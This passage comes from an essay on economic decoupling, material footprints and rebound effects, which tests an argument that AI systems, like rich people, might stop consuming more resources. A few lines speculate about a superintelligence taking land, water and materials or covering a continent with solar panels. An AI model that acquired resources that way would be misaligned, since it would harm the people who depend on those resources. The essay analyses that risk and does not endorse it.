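|---|---|---|---|
| Hubacek and colleagues | 2015–2018 | Production | 32 |
| Hubacek and colleagues | 2015–2018 | Consumption | 23 |
| ECIU | 2006–2015 | Consumption | 32 |
| ECIU | 2015–2023 | Consumption | 43 |
| Global Carbon Budget | 2006–2015 | Territorial | 22 (significant falls only) |
| Global Carbon Budget | 2016–2025 | Territorial | 40 (significant falls only) |
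| Global Carbon Budget | 2019–2025 | Territorial | 59 (not all significant) |

ECIU's count for 2006 to 2015 is higher than the Global Carbon Budget's, even though ECIU allows for imports, which usually lowers such counts. This is probably because ECIU doesn't test for statistical significance, so a country whose emissions fell by a fraction of a per cent between two particular years counts as much as one that cut them by a third. Results for individual countries can also differ between studies. Green lists Switzerland among the countries with the largest proportional cuts, while Parrique, who uses slightly later years and includes methane and other greenhouse gases, finds a small rise.

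The cuts are also slow compared with the growth elsewhere. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, 2026) gives the average yearly change in emissions over the decade to 2024 as −2.5 per cent in the European Union, −1.2 per cent in the United States, +2.5 per cent in China and +3.6 per cent in India. At those rates, emissions would fall over ten years by about 22 per cent in the European Union and 11 per cent in the United States.

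Countries differ as much in their emissions per person as in their emissions trends. Friedlingstein's figures for 2024, converted from carbon to carbon dioxide, come to about 14 tonnes per person in the United States, 9 in China, 5.5 in the European Union and 2 in India. Americans are richer than Europeans on average and emit more than twice as much per person. If wealth itself reduced emissions at high incomes, one would expect Americans to emit less than Europeans.

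### What cleaner energy contributed

World emissions have nearly stopped growing. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from clearing forests, grew by 0.3 per cent a year between 2016 and 2025, down from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before. Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, though the projection ranges from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent.

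The war with Iran is the main cause of the dip. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage for much of the world's oil. Oil became scarce and expensive, so people burned less of it, and emissions from oil fell by 1.9 per cent. CSIRO's chart of emissions since 1960 also shows falls of 1.5 per cent in the financial crisis of 2009 and 5.7 per cent in the pandemic year of 2020. Emissions climbed again after each one.

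Most of the longer slowdown comes from cleaner energy. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now meets about two thirds of the yearly increase in world energy demand, and half of the emissions this avoids are in China. Deng, Zhu and colleagues estimate in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (2026) that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Emissions from power stations fell by 0.9 per cent that year, although total world emissions rose by 0.7 per cent.

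Estimates of clean electricity's contribution depend on what researchers count. The Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of companies and experts that promotes clean energy, finds in its *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) that clean electricity met only about 40 per cent of new energy demand in 2025, because much of the growth was in fuels for heating, transport and industry. Either way, demand grew, with world electricity use rising by 3 per cent and total energy supply by about 1 per cent.

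Cleaner power cuts pollution without requiring anyone to consume less, but solar panels and wind turbines need land, copper and steel. An AI that ran its computers entirely on solar power would emit very little and could still cover a continent with panels.

### Energy

The widest survey of research on decoupling is a two-part review from 2020. For the first part, Dominik Wiedenhofer and colleagues searched two large databases of academic literature and asked experts for further titles. From 11,609 references, they selected 835 articles and book chapters that measured how GDP moved with energy, materials or emissions. The second part, *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2020), brings together the findings.

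The review's results for energy differ between primary energy and useful exergy. Primary energy is the energy in coal, oil, sunlight and other sources before conversion. Much of it is lost as waste heat in power stations and engines. The rest turns wheels, lights rooms and heats steel, and engineers measure it as useful exergy, which weights energy by how much work it can do. Haberl and colleagues found that economies can decouple from primary energy largely to the extent that they lose less of it in conversion. Relative decoupling is common for materials and emissions, but they did not find it to be common for useful exergy.

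Suppose a hypothetical economy needs 30 units of useful work. If it converts 20 per cent of its primary energy into useful work, it uses 150 units of primary energy. If it converts 30 per cent, it uses only 100. Its official energy use falls by a third, but its people have as much heat, light and motion as before. If they then want a fifth more of these, the economy needs 120 units of primary energy, still well below the original 150.

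American energy use seems to have followed roughly this course. In *More from Less*, Andrew McAfee notes that the United States used almost 2 per cent less energy in 2017 than at its peak in 2008, although its economy had grown by more than 15 per cent. Over those years American utilities replaced many coal plants with gas plants, which turn more of their fuel into electricity. This saving of a natural resource supports Smith's claim that rich countries can put less strain on nature, but it is poor evidence that rich people eventually stop wanting more of what energy does for them.

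Energy conversion also has a physical limit of 100 per cent efficiency, so efficiency gains can't offset growing demand for useful work indefinitely, though most countries still have plenty of room to improve.

### Materials

For materials, Haberl and colleagues found that relative decoupling is frequent and long-term absolute decoupling is rare. *Decoupling for ecological sustainability* (Vadén, Lähde and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 179 articles published between 1990 and 2019, recording evidence only of absolute decoupling and the area, period and share of the economy it covered. The review found absolute decoupling of carbon dioxide and sulphur oxides from GDP, and countries where the use of land, or of water from rivers, lakes and aquifers, fell while the economy grew. It found no country where total resource use fell while the economy grew.

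The cases of land and water favour Smith, since those are two of the three resources he says a superintelligence might take. However, Vadén and colleagues warn that a region can reduce its own use of a resource by buying products from elsewhere. Nearly half of the articles they reviewed concerned only China or parts of it, so the sample is a weak guide to very rich countries. They also accepted each article's findings at face value.

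World totals avoid the problem of imports because they count materials wherever they are extracted. According to the International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*, people extracted about 30 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and about 106 billion in 2024. Extraction per person rose from about 23 kilograms a day to 39. Income per person rose faster, so material use has decoupled from income in relative terms. Much of the extra material went into roads and buildings in countries that were poor in 1970, so the increase doesn't refute a claim about countries that are already rich.

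Judging how much material rich countries use requires their material footprints, which count all the raw materials extracted anywhere in the world to supply what a country finally uses. In 2015 Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues published footprints for 186 countries. On average, a country with 10 per cent more GDP had a footprint about 6 per cent larger. As countries grew richer, they tended to extract a smaller share of their materials at home and import more, so measures that left out extraction abroad understated their material use.

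Newer data have changed this result somewhat. *Evaluating decoupling Evidence* (Requena-i-Mora and Brockington, 2026) uses revised United Nations footprints for 105 countries from 1970 to 2022 and fits each country's data with the kind of curve economists use for the environmental Kuznets hypothesis. In 25 countries, the footprint per person rose with income and then fell, peaking within the range of incomes the country had reached.

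That finding is notable because the two researchers are sceptical of green growth. But the list includes Haiti, Somalia, Niger and Burundi as well as the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Austria, so it doesn't look like a list of rich societies that have all they want. The United States, Smith and McAfee's main example, is not on it.

Requena-i-Mora and Brockington repeated the test with two more flexible methods that don't assume a hill shape. To pass, a country needed enough data beyond the peak and a fall large and lasting enough to stand out from the noise. Eight countries passed with both methods: Bahrain, Benin, Cuba, Malta, Papua New Guinea, Portugal, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Another seven, including Germany, Japan, Austria and Spain, passed with only one. Ten, including Belgium, failed with both.

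The reasons for the falls also vary, and in Zambia, Papua New Guinea and Cuba they have little to do with wealth. The first two export commodities, so their national income can rise with world prices while people at home use no more. In Cuba, fuel shortages and import limits hold down consumption.

When the two researchers pooled all 105 countries, the hill-shaped curve disappeared. A 1 per cent rise in income went with a rise of about 0.5 per cent in the footprint per person, close to the 2015 estimate. This response barely changes with income, and in a country seven times as rich as the average it would be about 0.55 per cent instead of 0.51. The researchers describe material use as accelerating at higher incomes because the squared term in their equation is positive, but its coefficient is only 0.01. The footprint grows about half as fast as income at every level, which is only relative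 decoupling.

### How the time frame changes the result

Requena-i-Mora and Brockington also tested whether the result depends on the choice of years. They chose the United Kingdom because writers often present it as a model of green growth and its records go back a long way.

| Period | Income per person at which the British material footprint peaks |
|---|---|
| 1990–2021 | $31,469 |
| 1970–2024 | $31,818 |
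| 1875–2024 | about $126 million |

Over the longest period, the curve peaks at an income far beyond what any country will reach soon, so in practice it only rises. The paper concludes that the recent fall is a temporary fluctuation around a long upward trend, and that advocates of green growth have picked a period that suits their argument.

This goes further than the evidence allows. When a series rises for well over a century and falls only in its last few years, a single curve fitted to the whole series mostly reflects the rise. It would barely show the recent fall, whether that was the start of a permanent change or a brief dip. When the researchers checked, they found that only about eight yearly observations in the long series lie beyond the turning point, which is too few to show whether Britain has changed for good.

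The early part of the series is also an estimate. Nobody measured material footprints in 1875, so the researchers reconstructed them from older data on materials used within Britain, together with trade, household consumption, investment and the size of the service sector. Household consumption and investment are large parts of GDP, so a footprint built partly from them will tend to move with GDP, and the long-run link may look tighter than it was.

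Revisions to the data have pushed in the other direction. The United Nations lowered its estimates of the British footprint by 2.88 tonnes per person for 1970 and 1.80 tonnes for 1980. This made the later rise steeper and the hill-shaped curve more pronounced. Requena-i-Mora and Brockington think such revisions partly explain why they found more decoupled countries than earlier studies did. Both sides should treat the result with some caution because it depends so much on which edition of the database is used.

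### Recessions

The 2008 financial crisis may explain Europe's falling footprints more simply. Requena-i-Mora and Brockington report that the declines in Britain, Germany, Belgium, Austria and Spain followed the collapse in finance and housing. Sand, gravel and cement are heavy, so a country that stops building houses cuts its footprint sharply even if its people keep buying as much as before. Earlier research they cite found absolute decoupling in high-income countries only during periods of low growth, as with the slower economy in the first table.

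For carbon dioxide, the evidence suggests that recessions were only part of the reason emissions peaked. *Most industrialised countries have peaked carbon dioxide emissions during economic crises* (Lilliestam, 2023) attributes the peaks to structural change that the crises strengthened. For example, companies may close the oldest and dirtiest plants first in a recession, then build cleaner ones when demand recovers.

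Emissions in the European Union kept falling after growth returned, so a recession alone probably did not cause the fall. They fell by 2.5 per cent a year over the decade to 2024, a period mostly of growth apart from the pandemic. Material use has not declined as clearly in most rich countries. A new housing boom would be a good test of whether European material footprints stay down when people start building again.

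### American materials that peaked

The strongest evidence for Smith comes from the United States and from individual materials. Jesse Ausubel, an environmental scientist at Rockefeller University, described in his 2015 essay *The Return of Nature* how he and two colleagues traced American use of 100 commodities from 1900 to 2010. Total use of 36 had peaked and was falling. Another 53 had peaked relative to the size of the economy, though not yet in total. Only 11 were still growing both in total and relative to the economy.

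McAfee extended the argument in *More from Less*. Of 72 resources that the US Geological Survey tracks, from aluminium to zinc, he found that all but six were past their peak use. He credits competition and technology for the decline. Metal costs money, so companies that make drinks cans have a reason to use less of it in each one, and cans have become much lighter over the decades. One smartphone can replace a camera, a radio, an alarm clock and a shelf of maps.

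Farming is the most impressive example. Ausubel notes that American farmers have increased their maize harvest about fivefold since around 1940 without using more land. Imports can't explain this, because the US has long exported large amounts of maize, and a recession can't either, because the trend has lasted for most of a century.

Imports are a bigger problem for the metals. The Geological Survey's usual measure, apparent consumption, is roughly domestic production plus imports minus exports of the material itself. It counts imported rolls of steel but not the steel in imported cars or washing machines, so a country that starts importing washing machines instead of making them will seem to use less steel. Material footprints include the materials in imported goods, and on that measure the United States does not appear among the countries that have passed a peak.

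The two kinds of evidence also measure different things. McAfee's count of peaks treats each resource separately, so it can record a fall in one material without the rise in its substitute. Telephone companies used less copper when they replaced copper cable with glass fibre, and carmakers used less steel when they replaced it with aluminium and plastic. The count also treats gold and gravel as equally important, while a footprint adds up unlike things by weight, which Smith objects to.

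Even after these deductions, much of the American case holds. Prices gave companies a lasting reason to use less of many materials per product, and the savings in farmland and fresh water were large enough to hold down total use during decades of growth. But by 2010, use of 53 of Ausubel's 100 commodities had fallen only relative to GDP, which is relative decoupling. Writers who add these to the 36 to claim that America is dematerialising overstate the result.

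### Green growth and degrowth

The debate over this evidence is mostly about what governments should do. Haberl and colleagues sort the research into camps by its priorities. The green growth camp holds that a country can cut its emissions or resource use enough without changing its path of economic growth. The OECD, the World Bank and the United Nations Environment Programme have promoted this view, though their definitions vary and some count relative decoupling as success. The degrowth camp puts cuts in resource use and emissions ahead of growth.

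Vadén and colleagues stress that supporters of degrowth expect GDP to fall as a side effect and don't want this for its own sake. These supporters think people can live well with less production. Supporters of agrowth, a related position, are indifferent to GDP. They would have governments limit pollution and resource use and accept whatever growth or shrinkage followed.

They disagree mainly about speed. CSIRO estimates that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C, or another 1,035 billion tonnes for 2 °C. The world emits 43.3 billion tonnes a year. If emissions fell by a constant percentage every year from now on, they would have to fall by about 22% a year to meet the 1.5 °C target and about 4% a year to meet the 2 °C target.

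To cut emissions by 4 per cent a year for the 2 °C target while the world economy grows by 2 per cent, emissions per dollar have to fall by about 6 per cent a year. They would have to fall by 4 per cent a year if the economy didn't grow, and by about 2 per cent if it shrank by 2 per cent a year. In 2025 they fell by about 2.6 per cent, which would be enough only if the economy shrank, so the arithmetic supports the degrowth argument for this target. For 1.5 °C, ending growth would lower the required fall only from about 24 per cent a year to 22, and both rates are far beyond anything the world has managed.

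Defenders of green growth can answer that intensity doesn't fall at a fixed rate. Solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles have spread faster than most forecasters expected, and a shrinking economy may invest less in replacing its old power stations. Le Quéré thinks global emissions could start falling within a few years if the growth of clean energy speeds up further. Haberl and colleagues are less hopeful, concluding that decoupling at the rates observed so far can't deliver large and rapid cuts, and that governments also need to enforce absolute limits and encourage people to consume less.

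Smith's analogy requires only that becoming rich causes countries to stop increasing their use of nature, not that they cut it fast enough to meet a climate target. Requena-i-Mora and Brockington point out that Britain still uses far more than 6.3 tonnes of materials per person, a sustainable level they adopt for illustration, but this is no objection to the analogy. A more serious problem for the analogy is that neither supporters of green growth nor supporters of degrowth expect people to lose interest in having more just because they have become rich enough. The first group relies on new technology, investment and policy, and the second on limits and a change in what societies aim for.

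### Has the consumption of goods levelled off?

Services have taken a growing share of spending, but spending on goods can still rise. Suppose a household spends $30,000 a year, half of it on goods, and later spends $60,000, a third of it on goods. Its spending on goods has risen from $15,000 to $20,000, even though their share has fallen. Changes in prices can also shift the shares. Over the past few decades, medical care and education became much more expensive in the United States compared with clothes, toys and electronics. When that happens, the share of spending that goes to services can increase even if people buy more goods every year and no more services.

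In the American national accounts, goods fell from more than half of consumer spending in 1960 to about a third today. But Americans' total spending on goods, adjusted for inflation, rose by more than half between 2000 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts. The population grew by only about a fifth in that time, so the average person bought considerably more.

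Smith could object that these figures don't measure physical quantities. When a new laptop is twice as fast as an old one at the same price, government statisticians count some of the improvement as extra consumption, although the new laptop may weigh less. This is a good objection, and it means that spending on goods can rise while the use of many materials stays flat. It also means that people's demand for more and better goods has kept growing while engineers found ways to meet it with less metal, fuel or land per unit.

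The claim that goods consumption has levelled off is wrong for rich countries in general. A narrower version is right for American farmland, fresh water and a number of individual materials, and plausible for the total material footprints of a few countries such as the United Kingdom. Smith thinks a superintelligence would have no use for unlimited amounts of some of these resources. But the savings don't show that people wanted less. American farmers stopped needing more land for maize because each hectare yielded more, and they kept growing more maize.

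## Rebound effects: when efficiency raises consumption

If demand for American maize had grown faster than yields, farmers would have needed more land for it, even though each hectare produced more. Coal, petrol and electricity work the same way. When people learn to use a resource more efficiently, whatever they do with it becomes cheaper, and they may do so much more of it that they use more of the resource in total.

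### Jevons and the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate

The English economist William Stanley Jevons made this argument about coal in his 1865 book *The Coal Question*. In the preface, he called Britain's mines "literally inexhaustible" but worried that the British might "some day have to pay dear for fuel". He rejected the idea that more efficient engines would postpone that day. Better steam engines made coal power cheaper, so firms used it in more places. Scottish ironmakers, for example, cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, but their total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Their iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold.

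John Maynard Keynes said in 1936 that Jevons's case about coal was "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014). The Scottish example does leave out the fact that Britain was building railways in those years and would have wanted far more iron even without the better furnaces. To show that efficiency raised coal use, we would have to compare actual use with what it would have been without those furnaces, which nobody can observe.

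*The Energy Efficiency Rebound Effect in General Equilibrium* (Böhringer and Rivers, 2018) credits the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Len Brookes with putting Jevons's insight into modern terms, in papers of 1980 and 1990. *The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007) describes the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate, named after them, as the claim that if energy prices don't change, any efficiency improvement that pays for itself will inevitably raise a country's energy use above what it would otherwise have been. Sorrell, who led a review of more than 500 studies and reports for the UK Energy Research Centre, concluded that researchers had not verified the postulate, but that the arguments for it deserved more attention than they had received.

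### How much of the saving disappears

Economists measure the rebound effect by comparing two savings:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

The expected saving is what an engineer would calculate by assuming that people use the device exactly as before. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours, but its owner runs it more and uses 1 of them. The actual saving is 9, so the rebound is 10 per cent of the expected saving. A rebound of 100 per cent cancels the whole saving. Above 100 per cent, the improvement raises energy use, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox. The rebound can also be negative, if people save more than the engineer expected.

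For a single service, such as lighting or driving, the size of the rebound follows from how strongly people respond to its price. Let *E* be the energy used and *n* the efficiency, so that the amount of the service is *S* = *nE*. If energy costs *p* per unit, the service costs *p*/*n* per unit. Suppose that demand for the service has a constant price elasticity *e*, with *k* standing for everything else that affects demand:

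*S* = *k*(*p*/*n*)⁻ᵉ

Dividing by *n* gives the energy needed:

*E* = *S*/*n* = *kp*⁻ᵉ × *n*ᵉ⁻¹

Energy use therefore varies as *n*ᵉ⁻¹ when the price of energy is fixed. Greater efficiency lowers energy use if *e* is below 1, because the exponent is then negative, and raises it if *e* is above 1. The table shows what happens when efficiency doubles, which would be expected to save half of the energy.

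| Price elasticity of the service | Use of the service afterwards | Energy use afterwards | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 107% | 54% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 141% | 71% | 41% |
| 1 | 200% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283% | 141% | 183% |

For a very small improvement, the rebound equals the elasticity, so economists can estimate the rebound from how people respond to fuel prices.

The derivation assumes that energy is the only cost of the service, which is seldom true. Jevons warned that an improved engine costs more to buy and maintain than a simple one (the passage is reproduced in *Quotes, data and comments*). Suppose fuel makes up a quarter of the full cost of driving a kilometre. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then lowers the full cost by only about 0.25 per cent, so the rebound is about a quarter of the elasticity with respect to full cost. Backfire would require that elasticity to exceed 4.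 This is one reason Sorrell expects small direct rebounds for electronic appliances, whose owners hardly think about the electricity when they switch them on.

### From one car to the whole economy

The effect on the improved service is only the direct rebound. Take an invented driver who covers 15,000 kilometres a year in a car that burns 8 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres, or 1,200 litres a year. A new car that burns 6 litres should save 300 litres a year. The saving might then shrink as follows:

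| Type of rebound | What happens | Petrol or equivalent used | Share of expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The driver travels 5% further | 45 litres | 15% |
| Indirect | The driver spends some of the saved money on a flight | 30 litres | 10% |
| Economy-wide, through prices | Many people buy such cars, oil gets cheaper, and others burn more of it | 60 litres | 20% |
| Economy-wide, through growth | Cheaper transport lets businesses expand | 15 litres | 5% |
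| Total | | 150 litres | 50% |

The indirect effect depends on what the driver buys. A flight takes far more energy per dollar than books or films. Writers differ on where the indirect effect ends and the economy-wide one begins. Many use "economy-wide rebound" for the total of all these effects, which is what the estimates below measure.

The price effect depends on how oil producers and oil users respond to a lower price. For small changes, it equals the elasticity of demand divided by the sum of the elasticities of demand and supply. With a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1, it is 0.4/1.4, or about 29 per cent. Gillingham and colleagues think that 20 to 30 per cent is realistic for oil. The price effect can't cause backfire by itself, because the price falls only if people use less oil overall.

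Jevons was mainly describing the growth effect, in which better engines made whole industries larger. Economists know less about this effect than about the other rebound effects. A technology may spread from one industry to another, or investors may put more money into energy-intensive industries because these have become more profitable.

### Free improvements and required ones

Gillingham and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about rebound comes from mixing up two kinds of efficiency improvement. One is a breakthrough that lets a manufacturer make the same product use less energy at no extra cost. The other is an improvement that a government requires or subsidises, which often changes the product's price and other features.

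If a rule makes air conditioners more efficient but also more expensive, buyers have less money to spend on flights, and the indirect rebound is smaller. If the rule costs them more than they save on electricity, they may cut back on other purchases, and the total rebound can be negative. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, cites a model by Don Fullerton and Chi Ta in which tightening a costly standard does this. In the same model, a cost-saving invention causes backfire if a binding standard is already in force. Because manufacturers already have to meet the standard, the invention saves no energy directly. It only makes compliance cheaper, and people spend the money they save.

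Government programmes can also produce a large apparent rebound because the new product is better in ways other than efficiency. Mexico paid households to replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. Households that replaced a refrigerator used only 7 per cent less electricity, and those that replaced an air conditioner used more. Gillingham and colleagues suggest that the new refrigerators may have been larger and the air conditioners quieter. The subsidy also left households with more money. The results therefore do not show how people would respond to a change in efficiency alone.

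This distinction matters for McAfee's account of American materials use, in which companies saved metal to cut their costs. Improvements that cut costs are the most likely to make people buy more, so the fall in total use of many metals is more impressive than it would be if regulations had forced companies to save metal in ways that raised their costs.

### Household studies and saturated demand

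The most reliable evidence concerns the direct effect in rich countries. Gillingham and colleagues selected recent studies of driving, petrol and household electricity that tracked prices and use over time or were close to experiments. They gave less weight to studies that only compare households at one moment, since people who face different prices often differ in other ways. The elasticity was about 0.1 for household electricity in Illinois, 0.08 for driving in Canada and 0.23 for driving new cars in California. A German study of driving found 0.46, perhaps because German drivers have better public transport to switch to. Most of the studies imply a direct rebound of 5 to 25 per cent.

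These figures assume people respond to a more efficient car as they would to cheaper petrol. Some evidence suggests they respond less to efficiency, since drivers see the price of petrol every time they fill up. Other studies find an equal or larger response. Most of the estimates also cover only a few years, and over a longer period people can buy a second car or move further from work.

Direct rebounds are small when people already have about as much of a service as they want. A family that keeps its house at a comfortable 21 °C won't heat it to 28 °C after getting a more efficient boiler, but one that could afford to heat only one room may well heat the others. American petrol use similarly became less responsive to price over time. In the short run, a 10 per cent price rise reduced it by about 2 to 3 per cent in the late 1970s, but by less than 1 per cent between 2001 and 2006.

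Sorrell puts the direct rebound in rich countries below 30 per cent for heating, cooling and driving, and expects it to decline as demand saturates. He expects larger rebounds in poor countries, sometimes above 100 per cent. Gillingham and colleagues found elasticities of mostly 0.1 to 0.4 in poor countries, much the same as in rich ones, but they warn that the data are weak.

Saturation can take a very long time. British people used nearly 2,000 times as much artificial light per head in 2010 as in 1800, according to Visualizing Energy's *Long run consumption and price of energy services in the United Kingdom*, which uses data from the economist Roger Fouquet. Fouquet's *Long run demand for energy services* (2014) traced two centuries of British demand for heating, transport and lighting and found that people's responses to income and price generally grew stronger at first and weaker later.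 New technologies interrupted this pattern. According to the working-paper version, they raised demand again by bringing in poorer customers or offering richer ones something new. Electric light, for instance, was cleaner and safer than gas as well as cheaper. Demand that looks saturated may therefore be saturated only for the current product.

Small direct rebounds are some of the best evidence for Smith's idea of satiation, because they show that people use little more of a service when it becomes cheaper. But people who are satiated with one service have money left to spend on others. Gillingham and colleagues add 5 to 15 per cent for this respending, for a total rebound of 20 to 40 per cent for households. Stern cites a British study that allowed for both respending and switching between goods. It put the total rebound, measured in greenhouse gas emissions, at 41 per cent for gas, 48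 per cent for electricity and 78 per cent for vehicle fuel.

### Estimates for the whole economy

Most estimates of economy-wide rebound come from computable general equilibrium models. These are large systems of equations that represent an economy's industries, households and trade, fitted to its national accounts. Researchers raise the productivity of energy in the model, let all prices and wages adjust, and compare the result with a run without the increase.

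In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 21 studies of this kind and found an average rebound of 58 per cent and a median of 55 per cent. Böhringer and Rivers, using a model of this kind, estimated a rebound of 67 per cent from an efficiency improvement in American manufacturing. About two thirds of that came from how manufacturers and consumers responded with prices held fixed, and the rest came from changes in the wider economy. Of those wider changes, about half the effect came from changes in what the economy produced, a quarter from cheaper energy and a quarter from extra investment.

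The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Two of the studies that Brockway and colleagues reviewed simulated the same 5 per cent efficiency improvement across all industries. The rebound was about 30 per cent in the United Kingdom and more than 130 per cent in Scotland. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so its power stations expanded in the model when they became more competitive. Some of the extra Scottish production would presumably have replaced production elsewhere, so a backfire in Scotland doesn't necessarily mean a global one.

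Brockway and colleagues also reviewed 12 studies that used other methods, in which the rebound averaged 71 per cent. A few extreme results, including one of 208 per cent for China, pull that average up, and the median is about 56 per cent. One of the 12 studies found a rebound of 90 per cent in the short run and −36 per cent in the long run. The average includes the short-run figure, and using the long-run figure instead would lower it to about 60 per cent.

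The highest recent estimates of the rebound effect come from time series. In *Do Energy Efficiency Improvements Reduce Energy Use?*, Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2022) used monthly data on energy use, energy prices and GDP in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. They condensed dozens of other economic series, such as exchange rates and unemployment, into two summary measures. Their model predicts each month's energy use from data for the preceding months. When energy use fell unexpectedly, and GDP, prices and the summary measures did not explain the fall, they interpreted it as an improvement in efficiency. They found that 78 to 101 per cent of the initial fall disappeared within two years.

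In *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, Santetti (2025) applied a similar method to American data from 1976 to 2024, but let the relations between the variables change over time. In most periods, the rebound was close to 100 per cent within about three years. It clearly exceeded 100 per cent only in the 1990s, when energy was getting cheaper and the economy was growing fast.

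| Evidence | Source | Economy-wide rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 21 studies with equilibrium models | Brockway and colleagues | 58% on average |
| 12 studies with other methods | Brockway and colleagues | 71% on average |
| Equilibrium model of US manufacturing | Böhringer and Rivers | 67% |
| Time series, five rich countries | Berner and colleagues | 78–101% after two years |
| Time series, United States | Santetti | Close to 100% after three years |
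| Judgement based on several kinds of evidence | Gillingham and colleagues | Usually no more than 60% |

### Why economists dispute the large estimates

Gillingham and colleagues reach their upper estimate of 60 per cent by adding 30 percentage points for households, 25 for the price effect and 5 for growth, and they call it a subjective assessment. Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebounds may erode more than half of the expected savings. A rebound of 55 per cent would be consistent with both estimates. The remaining disagreement is over whether rebounds cancel about half of the expected savings or nearly all of them.

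The size of the rebound depends largely on how easily firms can use energy in place of workers and machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero if a firm needs energy and other inputs in fixed proportions and rises as they become easier to substitute for each other. In a simple model by Harry Saunders, which Stern explains, if the price of energy stays fixed, the short-run rebound is σ/(1 − *s*), where *s* is energy's share of costs. If *s* is 0.1, a σ of 0.3 gives a rebound of 33 per cent and a σ of 0.7 gives 78 per cent. At that share, backfire requires a σ above 0.9.

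Stern cites some research that puts σ between 0.6 and 1, and other research that mostly puts it well below 0.6. Gillingham and colleagues argue that energy and other inputs are hard to substitute for each other, so the growth effect should be small. They support this by citing a model that assumes a σ of 0.8. But in Saunders's formula that value gives a rebound of 89 per cent, so their example is consistent with a very large rebound, though not with backfire.

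Time-series studies don't need an assumed value for σ, but it is unclear whether they measure efficiency. A mild winter month would also reduce energy use unexpectedly, and use would return to normal when the weather did. A researcher could mistake this for an efficiency gain followed by a rebound of 100 per cent. Stern, one of Berner's co-authors, concedes that it is easy to question whether such studies have identified an efficiency improvement.

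Santetti's method is also badly suited to finding a permanent saving, because Santetti removed the long-run trend from energy use before estimating the model. A permanent saving would be part of that trend. The ups and downs that remain are temporary and tend to fade whatever caused them.

There is also historical evidence for a large rebound. Stern reports research showing that developing countries today use about as much energy per dollar of output as rich countries did at the same income, although the products they buy are much more efficient. To explain what offset those gains, Stern mentions a shift towards goods that take more energy and the movement of industry between countries. Greater efficiency may have caused the shift by making such goods cheaper, but people may also buy more cars and air conditioning simply because their incomes rise. In one model that Stern describes, efficiency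 causes a rebound of 50 per cent and income accounts for the rest of the gap.

Some of the low estimates are doubtful as well. Several studies of China measured efficiency by energy use per dollar of GDP and found rebounds of 30 to 77 per cent. But if firms respond to better machines by using more energy, energy use per dollar falls by less than the machines' efficiency rises. The measure therefore already includes much of the rebound, and Stern thinks such studies probably miss most of the rebound.

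The economy-wide evidence seems to best support a rebound that cancels more than half of the expected savings. Backfire, where greater efficiency raises total consumption, is possible across a whole economy, but nobody has shown that it is normal.

### When efficiency lowers total use

Efficiency is most likely to reduce the use of a resource when people already have nearly enough of the service it provides, or when the resource is a small part of what the service costs. Low price elasticity for the service doesn't guarantee this, because people can spend the money they save on something else that needs the same resource. Resource use is also more likely to fall if firms can't easily replace labour and machines with the cheaper resource, and if they can't win large new markets by cutting their prices.

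Backfire also depends on the type of technology. Sorrell thinks it is unlikely for products whose only purpose is to save energy, such as loft insulation, which keeps a house warm but doesn't create new industries. He considers it much more plausible for general-purpose technologies, which producers can put to many uses, especially while they are new. His examples are steam engines in the nineteenth century and electric motors in the early twentieth. These machines also made workers and capital more productive, so the economy grew and used more energy. Computing is also a general-purpose technology, which is one reason people now often bring up the Jevons paradox in discussions of AI.

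Even without backfire, total energy use can keep rising. Suppose that growing incomes would raise a country's energy use by 2 per cent a year if technology didn't improve, and that better technology should save 3 per cent a year. Without any rebound, energy use would fall by about 1 per cent a year. With a rebound of 50 per cent, the technology saves only 1.5 per cent, and energy use rises by about 0.5 per cent a year. That is still slower growth than there would be without the better technology. Visualizing Energy finds the same in two centuries of British history, when efficiency saved energy on balance but less than one might expect.

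A government that wants to be sure of reducing the use of a resource can limit that use directly. Sorrell recommends a carbon or energy price that rises as technology improves, so that driving or heating doesn't become cheaper. The price would also have to rise with incomes just to stop emissions from growing. Berner and colleagues point out that a tightening cap on carbon emissions would reduce fossil fuel use however large the rebound, and that greater efficiency would make the cap less costly to meet.

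## Which causes of lower consumption could apply to AI systems

A cap on carbon emissions applies equally to a data centre and a steelworks, because it works regardless of what the user wants. Most other causes of restraint depend on facts about people, who get full, breathe the air around their factories, and take about twenty years to raise a child. The third step of Smith's argument is that the same causes are present in AI systems, which requires each cause to have a counterpart in those systems.

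| Cause of restraint in people | Nearest counterpart for AI | What the counterpart could limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of bodies and time | The maximum power of one machine | One machine or one task |
| Demand for clean surroundings, enforced by law | Hardware's need for clean, cool conditions, and neighbours' objections to data centres | The sector |
| Prices | Bills for electricity and chips | The sector, and an agent with a budget |
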